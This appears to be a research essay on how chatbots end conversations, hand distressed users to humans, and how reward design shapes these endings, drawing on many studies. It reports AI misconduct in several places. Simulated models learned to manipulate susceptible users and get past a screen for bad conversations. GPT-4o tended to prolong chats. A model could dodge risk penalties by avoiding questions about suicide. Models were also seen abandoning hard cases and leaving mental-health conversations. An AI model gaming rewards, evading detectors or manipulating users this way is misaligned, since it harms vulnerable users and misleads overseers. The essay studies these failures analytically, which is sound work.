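Gemini 3.1 Pro announced an end most often, in 24 of 48 conversations, typically with a short line such as "I will leave the conversation here". GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this behaviour can differ between models from the same company. The automated judges agreed less with human coders on stepping back than on announced endings, so the labels for stepping back are less reliable.

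A chatbot that ends a conversation only by saying so can easily be drawn back into it. In four conversations, a model announced an end after the fourth message, and the script sent the fifth anyway. Only one of the four next replies announced an end again. A chatbot that says it is stopping and then carries on teaches the user that the announcement means nothing. After announcing an end, it should therefore keep its replies on the same subject short unless the user brings something new.

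The other weakness is that the summary comes from the model that took part in the spiral. If it has spent the night playing a research partner, it may list what it and the user have "proved". A fresh copy of the model, which reads the transcript without a role to keep up, would be a better choice to write the closing summary. The company could keep the hard stop for conversations in which the user ignores that summary and the chatbot keeps slipping back into the delusion.

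### Four users, four endings

**User abuse** is the strongest case for ending the conversation, provided the chatbot has first set a limit and given a warning. Designers were trying gradual responses before modern language models. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot research, describes an educational chatbot that told students who kept harassing it that it would report further abuse to their teacher. The survey also cites a 2005 warning that ignoring abuse may encourage worse abuse.

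An angry user often has a real problem, such as code that still doesn't run. Fixing it while objecting once to the insults may bring the conversation to a good end sooner than withdrawing would. Claude Fable 5 said in all 48 conversations that it was still available but usually did no work, which leaves a frustrated user with neither an answer nor a clear end. Models in the test seldom ended a conversation over frustration alone. On the two tasks that allow a comparison, they announced an end in 1 of 64 conversations with users who were frustrated but not insulting, and in 11 of 96 with abusive users.

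A chatbot gains nothing by ending the conversation when a user has finished their task. Someone who has just got a recipe needs only the recipe and perhaps a short goodbye, and a hard stop would be a nuisance if they came back ten minutes later to ask about the oven temperature. The exception is a user who asks the chatbot to end the conversation because they know they will otherwise keep going. Claude allows this, and the objection about paternalism doesn't apply because the user makes the choice. But if the user can immediately open a new chat, the stop is only a small obstacle. Someone who wants to be held to the decision would need a timed block like Auren's that they set themselves.

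**A user in a spiral.** The chatbot should first disagree plainly, then offer to close the conversation with a closing message written by a fresh copy of the model. It should end the chat outright only as a last step, when it cannot stop reinforcing the user's belief, and the old text should not carry over into the next chat. Claude's current rules don't provide for this. Many people in spirals are neither abusive nor making harmful requests, so they don't meet the conditions for ending a chat, and some are in the kind of mental health crisis in which the rules forbid ending it.

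A chatbot should not end a conversation with a suicidal user. Doing so could confirm the person's belief that nobody wants to hear from them, and the chatbot could no longer learn that the danger has grown. Qwen has left conversations about mental health, which shows that a model left to its own judgement may leave when a user is suicidal. This case can also overlap with the others. For example, a man who has sworn at the chatbot for an hour may then write that it doesn't matter because he won't be here tomorrow. A system that counts insults would be about to close the conversation, so it has to check for signs of danger before it applies any other rule. If it finds them, the chatbot should keep talking while it helps him reach a person.

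## When should a chatbot hand a person over to a human?

A suicidal user needs a person, but most hand-offs are harder to judge. A bank customer may wait forty minutes for an agent who knows less about card disputes than the chatbot, and a student may have turned to the chatbot because talking to their family went badly. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of this choice, which they call learning to defer.

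### Would the human do better?

Rejection learning lets a model decline cases it is unsure about, at a fixed penalty for each. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued that the decision to hand over a case should also depend on who receives it. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the model should give its own answer despite being unsure.

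Applied to a chatbot, the rule is to hand over when

L(chatbot) > L(human) + c

L(chatbot) is the expected loss if the chatbot carries on. To calculate it, one lists the ways the case could go wrong, multiplies the harm of each by its probability, and adds the results. L(human) is the same sum for the human who would actually take over, given that person's skills and workload. The transfer cost, c, covers staff time, the wait and the trouble of explaining everything again.

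Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let this cost vary by case. They also proved that if transfers have no cost and all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Suppose a mishandled card dispute costs a customer $40. The chatbot mishandles 30% of disputes and a human agent 5%, and a transfer costs $8. The chatbot's expected loss is 0.30 × $40 = $12. The human's is 0.05 × $40 = $2, or $10 with the transfer, so the chatbot should hand over. If the queue grows and the transfer cost rises to $11, the human's total is $13 and the chatbot should keep the case. At the original transfer cost, it should also keep an obscure dispute that the human would mishandle 25% of the time, because the human's total would be $10 + $8 = $18. The chatbot is equally unsure in all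 three cases, so a rule based only on its own confidence would treat them alike.

When to hand over also depends on whose losses count. The customer bears the $40 and the bank pays much of the $8, so a bank that looks only at its own costs will hand customers over too rarely, especially if it counts a chat as resolved only when the chatbot finishes it.

### Choosing the moment, and taking no for an answer

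A model that reads X-rays decides once per image whether to hand it to a human, but a chatbot can hand over after any message, so it also has to choose when. *Time to Transfer* (2020) proposed a model that would follow each customer-service chat and predict when the chatbot is about to fail or the customer is becoming upset.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, worked out when a system should hand medical treatment decisions to an expert. At each step, their system compares handing over now with waiting one more step, allowing for the option to hand over later. It hands over if it is likely enough that doing so now beats waiting by more than a set penalty for the transfer. Handing over too late can cause irreversible harm, while doing so too early burdens the expert. Joshi and colleagues suggest setting a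 lower penalty in critical care than in chronic care, so that the system calls for help sooner.

Joshi and colleagues assume that the expert takes over whenever the system asks, but a person in a conversation can refuse. Let g be the gain from a completed hand-off, q the probability that the person accepts, and d the harm done by an unwanted offer, for example by making them feel brushed off. Offering is worthwhile when

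qg > (1 − q)d

In the bank example, g is $12 − $10 = $2. If a refused offer does 50 cents of harm, the chatbot should make the offer whenever the customer is more than 20% likely to accept. If a refused offer does no harm, the chatbot should make it whenever there is any chance the customer will accept.

A chatbot may also be able to raise q by talking with the user first. Suppose a distressed user has a 20% chance of accepting a counsellor now and a 50% chance after ten more minutes of conversation. Ignoring the harm of a refusal, waiting gains 0.3g, which makes it worthwhile unless the delay is dangerous. If the user is in immediate danger, the chatbot should offer a counsellor at once.

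Refusals also weaken one advantage of learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's approach lets a model with limited capacity be trained to do well on the cases it will keep, at the expense of those the expert handles well. If this made a chatbot worse at crisis conversations, it would perform worst with the people who refuse a transfer.

### How chatbots refer people in a crisis

ChatGPT can show local helplines and encourage a user to contact emergency services, a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further option, available since May 2026, that lets adults name a friend, relative or carer as a trusted contact. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained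 staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat itself.

Parents could already get similar alerts about a teenager's linked account. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, some platforms also let users contact a crisis hotline from inside the chat.

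Audits suggest that general chatbots usually offer some route to help, but often an incomplete one. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side and set out what a good reply should contain. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

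When the researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations, they found that the model had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and had offered no route to a human at any point in only 5.5%. So roughly 2% of the recognised crises went without any referral, which is much less alarming than 35.3%. However, the models met all the recognition criteria in only about two thirds of the test runs, and their scores hardly differed between users thinking about harming themselves and users already acting on it.

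*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that several models responded fairly reliably when users stated a crisis outright, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied on stock replies.

Apps sold for mental health aren't obviously better. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored AI-powered apps on their crisis features, and they averaged 24.9 points out of 65. The highest-scoring app, Wysa, got 40.3.

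### How many people follow a referral?

A chatbot can pass every audit of this kind even if nobody gets help. Companies hold the data on who clicks a helpline link, but *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that nobody has publicly reported whether these features lead young people to use the services.

The most direct accounts come from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 American adults about a time they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept referring them to one. One person complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

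Many of them did get other help. Afterwards, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. None called a helpline, which is striking, but only four of the 53 said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Someone upset about a partner's infidelity may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them.

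The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an online questionnaire that lets people check how severe their suicidal thoughts are, and about 3,800 people a month complete it. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of those go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with high scorers who had little inclination to make contact, and asked them why. Half then got a message that addressed their reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half got standard advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

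Both figures are far above the website's usual rate, but the comparison is loose because the participants had volunteered and more than a third of those who entered the trial dropped out. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, one for the helpline and one to exit, and that choice may have mattered more than the wording before it. The most common reason for not wanting to talk, chosen by 27%, was that people thought their problems weren't serious enough. A chatbot could address that worry directly, but doing so in a single message didn't increase clicks in this trial.

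Evidence from search engines is mixed. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, found no link between seeing a helpline notice and searching less about suicide later, although search data don't show who called the helpline. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people called a national hotline from a page they had reached through an advert, even though a hotline banner had probably appeared above the advert.

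People also drop out after speaking to a human. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line referred to health care in 2006 and 2007. When interviewers phoned about two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through on the referral. The share was 76.7% among callers already in treatment and 26.1% among the rest. Of 151 suicidal callers who had not followed through, a quarter had found comparable help elsewhere.

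Researchers know much less about the other three quarters, or about people who see a phone number in a chat window and ignore it. The Dutch helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those who pressed "exit" called the next day. A company that measures success by how many referrals its chatbot makes would count all these people as successes.

### A phone number or a warm transfer?

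When a chatbot gives someone a phone number, they have to leave the conversation, make the call and start again with a stranger. In a warm transfer, the chatbot stays in the conversation until a human answers.

Some customer-service tests already make part of this distinction. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs that check replies, includes a test of whether a chatbot has connected a customer with a human. A live transfer or a ticket that a specialist will handle counts, but giving out a phone number or email address does not.

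Customer-service products can also spare people from repeating themselves. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass the conversation history to the human agent, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that an agent who has received the context may not have understood it.

In a crisis, a warm transfer might begin with the chatbot asking permission to bring in a counsellor and showing the user a two-sentence summary to approve or change. The chatbot would keep talking with the user until the counsellor had answered and the user had replied, so that the user could still write to it if the connection dropped. Trusted Contact does less, since it sends a notice to someone who may be asleep or at work.

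*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports on a mental health chatbot backed by clinicians. Within 30 days, 172 of 650 users set off at least one suicide-risk alert, mostly through their answers to a questionnaire and less often through what they wrote in conversation. Clinicians then tried to contact them, but reached only 73 (42%). The median time to the first attempt was seven minutes in cases where the records allowed a calculation.

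Those users may have put their phones down by the time the clinician tried to reach them. Transferring users while they are still typing might reach more of them, but this study didn't test that. Clinicians reached 73 users, 44 of whom were already receiving mental health support, so for many users the right human may be their current therapist.

### What therapy does before a crisis

Therapists end conversations routinely, not only in emergencies. A session typically lasts about an hour, and the next is often a week away. Many treatments also have a planned end, and the last few sessions prepare the patient to manage alone. The gaps between sessions are part of the treatment because they give patients time to think over what they heard and practise coping without the therapist.

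Therapy often falls short of this plan. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that people most commonly attend only one session, and someone who quits after one has not had a planned ending. Crisis lines also have frequent callers who come to depend on them. Still, a therapist has succeeded when a patient no longer needs to come, but a user who leaves for the same reason lowers the score of a chatbot judged on daily use.

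In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to argue that chatbot safety comes too late. Over six months, they conducted interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary study with 18 Americans who already used general assistants for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. Some sessions in the diaries lasted four hours. One participant said the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another said its continued questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the problem it had made worse.

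Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety features mainly act when distress becomes acute. By then a person may have spent months building a routine around the chatbot, hearing only their own side of a conflict and confiding less in friends. Vecchione and colleagues want chatbots to wind down long or repetitive conversations and to offer a hand-off to a human when someone relies on them heavily for serious distress, before a crisis begins.

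Learning to defer helps explain why a chatbot would miss such cases. Suppose an evening with the chatbot does someone 1 unit more harm than a course of therapy would over the same period, and finding a therapist takes 30 units of money, effort and waiting. If the chatbot weighs each evening separately, it never hands the person over, because 1 is less than 30. Yet after 31 evenings the person would have been better off with the therapist. Joshi and colleagues designed their system to avoid this short-sightedness, but a chatbot can do the same only by tracking use across sessions, which means storing very private information.

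The study excluded anyone in acute distress, so it is better evidence of how reliance develops than of how well crisis features work. Its participants were also few and probably more reflective than most users. The paper describes general assistants as engagement-optimised, which goes further than OpenAI's disclosures, although participants did complain about endless follow-up questions.

### When human help is scarce or unwelcome

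The most practical objection to handing people over is that no human may be available. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were not taking new patients. One of their participants couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate an online service offered.

Crisis lines face a similar problem of scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The Dutch helpline, which serves one small country, held about 151,000 conversations in all of 2022. If chatbots transferred everyone they flagged, queues would grow and c would rise for the people who most needed an answer. Live transfers therefore have to go first to those in the greatest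 danger. Friends and relatives can help many of the others without adding to a queue.

But friends and relatives are sometimes the problem. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, conflict or loss involving another person had triggered 40% of the crises. One woman's only support was the boyfriend she was having problems with. If she had named him as her trusted contact, an alert could have made things worse. About a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. As in Madras and colleagues' melanoma example, L(human) has to reflect the people this user can actually reach.

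That doesn't make the chatbot a good substitute. Ajmani and colleagues found that 79% of the people they surveyed were satisfied with it, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found less benefit among patients seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic. Of the 121 who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, 68% said it hadn't helped. Both samples are probably skewed, because people whom a chatbot had helped enough may never have come to the clinic, and Ajmani's American survey recruited people because they had used AI in a crisis.

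A referral can also feel like a rejection, particularly when the chatbot gives it at the first mention of distress and then repeats it. Some tests may encourage this repetition. *DistressBench* scores only the last reply. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations, and in 21% of the longer ones the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Training a model to pass such a test would teach it to repeat the referral in every message. When the researchers asked the models to compare their replies with ones that included the missing step, 39% of the explanations included an explicit argument that the omission was right. The researchers leave it to clinicians to decide whether the omissions were right.

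Ajmani and colleagues recommend a "bridge conversation", in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and practise what to say. It is meant to help users work through their reluctance, and it suits people who are not in immediate danger. It is still a proposal, based on interviews and survey answers. The Dutch result is a reason for caution, though that study used a tailored paragraph, which is a much weaker intervention than a conversation.

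If the person still says no, the chatbot could return to what they were talking about and leave a helpline button on the screen, which keeps the offer open without the chatbot repeating it. The chatbot should raise the subject again if the danger grows or if the person mentions someone they might be willing to call.

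## What reward would teach a chatbot to end well?

A developer can write some good endings into a product as rules, such as a helpline button that stays on the screen after the user has said no. But nobody can list in advance every point at which a conversation should stop, continue or pass to a human. A model has to learn that judgement in training, and it will do so only if a good ending earns a higher reward than either a longer conversation or a hasty goodbye. The obvious starting point is the reward researchers once used for restaurant phone lines, which gave a bonus for success and a small penalty for every turn.

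### A charge for every turn

In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward from a whole conversation. If B is the bonus for success and c is the cost of a turn, then

return = B × success − c × turns

Success is 1 if the user got what they came for and 0 otherwise. Its average over many conversations is the probability of success.

Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back from her landlord. The chatbot can draft a letter in three turns, and letters written this quickly work 60% of the time. If it first asks about the lease, the dates and the state of the flat, it needs eight turns, but the letter works 90% of the time. With B = 20, the short conversation has an average return of 12 − 3c and the long one 18 − 8c.

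| Cost per turn (c) | Close after 3 turns | Close after 8 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |

The better choice switches at c = 1.2. Extra turns increase the expected reward when each one raises the chance of success by more than c/B, so only the ratio of c to B matters. The longer conversation adds 30 percentage points over five extra turns, or 6 per turn. That is enough when c/B is 5%, as at c = 1, but not when it is 10%.

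Training can't determine the right value of c, because it depends on how much of the tenant's time a better letter is worth. She would probably accept eight turns to recover a month's rent but resent them for a recipe. With a single value for everything, the model will either end the deposit conversation too early or prolong the recipe one, so a developer would need to set a larger bonus when more is at stake.

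### How the formula abandons the hardest cases

Suppose a man has lost two appeals over a disability benefit, and ten more turns have only a 10% chance of finding grounds for a third. At c = 1, continuing has an expected reward of 0.1 × 20 − 10 = −8, while ending the conversation has a reward of 0. The chatbot therefore does better by ending it, and would continue only if the chance of success were above 50%.

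The formula's worst failure is that it teaches the chatbot to drop the users who need the most patience. Every turn carries the same penalty, but each turn achieves least for people who have tangled problems, write unclearly or need an explanation twice. Cutting c below 0.2 would keep the chatbot working on the man's appeal, but would also leave it little reason to stop when someone else's tenth revision barely improves on the ninth.

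Discounting is a gentler way to penalize long conversations. Each turn shrinks the value of an eventual success by a small percentage, with no other penalty. At 1% per turn, a 10% chance of success after ten turns is still worth about 1.8, more than the 0 for giving up. Discounting never makes trying worse than giving up, so the chatbot doesn't abandon the man. For the same reason, it would keep him in a nearly hopeless conversation if giving up were the only alternative.

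The chatbot could also hand him off to a benefits adviser. Suppose the hand-off carries a 4-point penalty and the adviser would win the appeal half the time. The hand-off is then worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6, which is more than closing or continuing under either scheme. But the chatbot has to get credit for a success that comes after it has left the conversation. If the company counts only problems the chatbot solves itself, the hand-off scores −4 and closing is again the highest-scoring option.

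The reward also has to cover danger. Suppose the man writes that he can't see the point of going on, and the developer subtracts 500 points whenever a conversation leaves someone at risk without help. Let r be the probability that he is at risk. Leaving the appeal aside, ending the conversation is worth −500r, and a hand-off that removes the danger is worth −4. The hand-off is better when

500r > 4, or r > 0.8%

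That threshold holds only if every hand-off works. If a hand-off works with probability a, the threshold rises to 0.8%/a. For the mental health chatbot whose clinicians reached 42% of the users they tried to contact, the threshold would be about 1.9%.

A penalty this large makes the chatbot very cautious. Of the people it hands over at the 0.8% threshold, 124 in every 125 are not in danger. That may be a reasonable trade-off when the hand-off is a quick check by a trained person, but it is a poor one when the hand-off is another helpline number.

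The penalty also has a loophole in real conversations, because developers can only penalise danger they know about. A model could reduce its penalties by steering away from questions that might lead someone to disclose suicidal thoughts. In a simulated conversation, the developer decides beforehand which users are at risk, so the penalty applies whether or not the risk comes up in the conversation.

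### Why the sign of the per-turn reward matters

A developer might also reward the quality of each reply. Suppose a judging model awards up to 1.5 points for every pleasant reply, while the penalty of 1 point per turn still applies. A chatbot that is always pleasant can now gain 0.5 points per turn. The tenant's eight-turn conversation then scores 18 + 4 = 22, but fifty pleasant turns that never produce a usable letter score 25, so the chatbot scores higher by prolonging the conversation, even though the developer didn't intend to reward length.

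Chai's label would have had the same effect in reinforcement learning. It gives a point to every reply except the last one or two, so a model trained to maximise the total would maximise the length of the conversation.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed this problem in imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. The methods it examined scored each step by its similarity to the expert's behaviour and implicitly gave 0 for everything after the end. In one common version, the score for a step is never negative, so an agent that finishes gives up future reward.

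The example has a start, a midpoint and a goal, and the expert goes straight from each to the next. The step from start to midpoint earns about 0.3 and the step from midpoint to goal about 0.48, while stepping backwards earns almost nothing. With a discount of 1% per step, the direct route earns a total of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the start once before finishing collects the 0.3 twice and gets about 1.06, so it scores higher than it would by copying the expert.

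If every step scores below zero, the agent has the opposite incentive and tends to finish as soon as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. An agent can also learn to finish early when scores can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent behaves so unlike the expert that it loses points at most steps, and commonly learns to end the task before it has learned to imitate anything.

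A chatbot trained with a penalty per turn could fail in the same way. If it rarely solves anything at first, nearly every turn only lowers its reward, and the easiest way to improve its score is to say goodbye immediately. A developer could start with no penalty and introduce one once the model succeeds reasonably often.

The sign of the reward can also make results look better than they are. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that when a task rewards staying active, a strictly positive score can produce good performance regardless of what the agent has learned about the expert. By the same logic, a chatbot that keeps conversations brief may have learned only that each turn lowers its reward. Testing it on people who need eight turns would reveal this.

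These experiments used simulated robots, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that can influence when an episode ends. A robot can prolong its task by walking in circles, whereas a chatbot can prolong a conversation only if the user stays, so survival bias would push it towards whatever stops people leaving.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by learning a separate reward for the end state, so that finishing could be worth more or less than continuing. The 2020 paper argues that this doesn't handle tasks with several possible endings, only some of which mean success. Conversations are such tasks, so each ending needs its own value. In the running example, the values would be as follows, before subtracting the penalty for turns.

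| How the conversation ends | Value |
|---|---|
| The user has what they came for | +20 |
| The problem remains, but nobody is at risk | 0 |
| A human takes over | −4, plus 20 if the human solves the problem |
| A user at risk has no help | −500 |

The values in the table don't depend on who ends the conversation. The chatbot gets the same reward when a user leaves after three turns with a good letter as when the chatbot politely says goodbye first. Applying the table to real conversations requires distinguishing solved problems from abandoned ones, which is a separate difficulty.

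### Why scoring single replies can't teach an ending

Much of the training for today's assistants rewards one reply at a time. A rater or reward model compares several replies to the same message and favours the most helpful. Suppose the tenant has the first draft of her letter. The chatbot could wish her luck, ask when her lease ended or rewrite the letter in three styles. The rewrites may well be rated highest because they look like the most work.

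But whether the chatbot should wish her luck depends on what would happen if the conversation continued. The first three turns have already happened, so they don't affect the choice, and closing now is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. Asking about the lease leads to five more turns and a 90% chance of success. That is worth 18 − 5 = 13 at c = 1, which is more than closing, but only 18 − 10 = 8 at c = 2. The goodbye is the same sentence in both cases, so a rater can't tell from it whether closing was the better choice.

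The model also needs a way to end a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a message format in which each assistant message is marked to show whether the assistant is ready to yield control. Yielding control ends the assistant's turn, but the user can still write again. To end the whole conversation, the model needs an extra command, like the one Anthropic gave Claude, and training then has to score each use of that command in light of the conversation it ended.

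Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed a way to score a reply by its consequences. While training a model, they let it draft a reply and had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user for the next few turns. The simulated user had a hidden goal, such as a particular article it wanted written. The researchers scored the resulting conversation, averaged the score over several possible continuations and trained the model towards replies with higher averages. Roughly, the score was

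score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length here means the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. Interactivity is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives the conversation for how engaging it is.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code straight away, but makes arbitrary choices, such as deleting common words. Another first asks what the user wants. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

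Wu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, using simulated users and three kinds of task. They compared the trained model with the original and with a version instructed to ask questions. Each cell in the table gives a quality score, then the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model wrote per conversation.

| Task | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
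|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 32.2; 2,490 | 35.0; 2,180 | 36.8; 2,000 |
| Writing code (share that passes tests) | 9.3%; 1,590 | 11.0%; 1,510 | 13.0%; 1,310 |
| Solving hard maths problems (share correct) | 11.0%; 3,400 | 12.5%; 2,900 | 16.5%; 2,370 |

The reward improved the model's results on every task while shortening its text, which matters more for endings than the size of the improvement. The abstract's average improvement of 18.5% is relative to the better of the two comparison models, so it looks larger than the differences in the table. The trained model still got most of the maths wrong. On the document task, looking ahead worked better than applying the same kinds of score to the immediate reply.

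The trained model also helped people in a study where 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models. Those using the trained model finished 10.4% faster than those using the original, and 56.9% of them rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those using the original. However, everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study shows that training on whole conversations can save time, but not that it teaches a model when to stop.

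It may even teach a model to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The researchers had trained this version on coding problems, where checking first often helps, and the habit seems to have carried over. Each needless question adds a turn to the conversation, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec directs the company's models to avoid them.

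The scoring formula has weaknesses of its own. The length penalty is capped at 1, so a conversation that reaches the cap can keep growing without losing more points. The interactivity score can also cancel the entire penalty. The judge gives that score once per conversation, not once per turn, so it can't accumulate like the points for pleasant replies. Still, a developer who wanted good endings would do better to drop this score, since a conversation can be very engaging even when it runs far too long.

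A proposed extension of the method would add a command that closes the conversation and give the simulated users a wider range of hidden needs. One user might have what she wants after three turns but be too polite to leave. Another might say thanks even though the letter is wrong, and another might be in danger but mention it only if the chatbot asks. The developer would write these facts, so the scoring program could check every ending against them.

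Its results would depend heavily on the simulated users. A language model playing a tenant doesn't get tired, put off going to bed or grow attached to the chatbot over six months. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines more broadly how useful such simulators are for building assistants. Looking far ahead also takes a lot of computation. With four draft replies and three continuations of each, scoring one choice takes 24 simulated turns at a two-turn horizon and 120 at a ten-turn horizon. Wu and colleagues settled on two turns as a good balance, but that is too few to predict how a conversation will develop over an evening.

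### Asking the next day

A company could instead ask the real user later. The next morning, the app might ask the tenant whether the conversation got her what she needed and whether it went on too long. Chai's method could use her answer with little change, by training the reward model to predict the next-day rating instead of whether the user writes back.

Such ratings would be much scarcer than Chai's labels. If an app has a million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them, it collects 10,000 ratings a day. At that rate, it would take about a week to match the smallest set of labels Chai used and more than three years to match the 12 million behind its best-known filter. The users who answer may also differ from those who don't, so the company might have to pay a random sample of users to respond.

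Waiting a day to question users has an advantage, though, because their answers could show whether they like the chatbot, which return visits don't show. In the British trial, some participants' desire to use a chatbot did not match how much they liked it. The delay would not help someone in a delusional spiral, who may wake up even more grateful to the chatbot for endorsing their supposed discovery.

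Using delayed ratings to reward good endings is best treated as a proposal. The rewards that Chai, Meta and OpenAI have described rely on more immediate signals, and researchers have used later questionnaires to measure a chatbot's effects rather than to train one.

### A limit that the model can't buy its way past

Suppose a developer subtracts 5 points whenever the chatbot pleads with a departing user. If the plea keeps the user around and earns 8 points from other parts of the reward, the model still gains 3 points by pleading. With a hard constraint, the developer instead trains the model to maximize its reward while keeping the rate of manipulative replies below a fixed limit, so extra reward can't make up for exceeding that limit. One standard method raises the penalty during training until the rate falls below the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

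A limit on manipulation across all conversations may not protect vulnerable users. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to single out the 2% of users who were susceptible. If a developer allows manipulation in 1% of all conversations, and everyone talks equally often, the model could stay within the limit while manipulating half of those users. A separate limit for heavy or vulnerable users would be safer, but the developer would have to identify them.

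A constraint also works only as well as the detector it relies on, and the chatbot in those simulations got past the screen for bad conversations. At goodbyes, a detector would probably catch a description of someone grabbing the user's arm but miss "one more thing", which is more effective at keeping the user talking.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a ban of this kind, which rules out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, both in its own products and in those other companies build on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with its October 2026 successor and found the ban unchanged. But a published policy doesn't put a measured limit into training, and such a limit on manipulative goodbyes is still a proposal.

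### Leaving length out

The simplest alternative is to set c to zero and reward only success. The chatbot then has no incentive to abandon the man with the appeal, and it earns no bonus for keeping anyone talking. In the tenant's case, the eight-turn conversation scores higher, 18 to 12. But an eighty-turn conversation with a 91% chance of success would score higher still, because the reward no longer accounts for her time.

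In practice she would leave long before then, which limits the damage. The larger problem is that once she has her letter, the reward is the same whether the chatbot says goodbye or starts another topic, so any small preference from elsewhere in training can decide which it does. If raters slightly favour replies that end with an offer of more help, the chatbot will make the offer every time.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that a chatbot can learn to prolong conversations even when session length isn't part of its reward. Staff found the April 2025 update too eager to keep talking, though the company's partial list of rewards didn't include session length. Taking length out of the reward is sensible, but approval ratings and the choice between candidate models can still favor longer conversations.

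### Principles in writing

A developer can also describe good behaviour in ordinary language and train the model to match it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

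Anthropic's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably keep coming back for more. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. This test is a better measure of a good ending than any count of turns. A tenant could return every week with a new housing problem and pass it, while a person who talks until three every morning and wishes she didn't would raise doubts.

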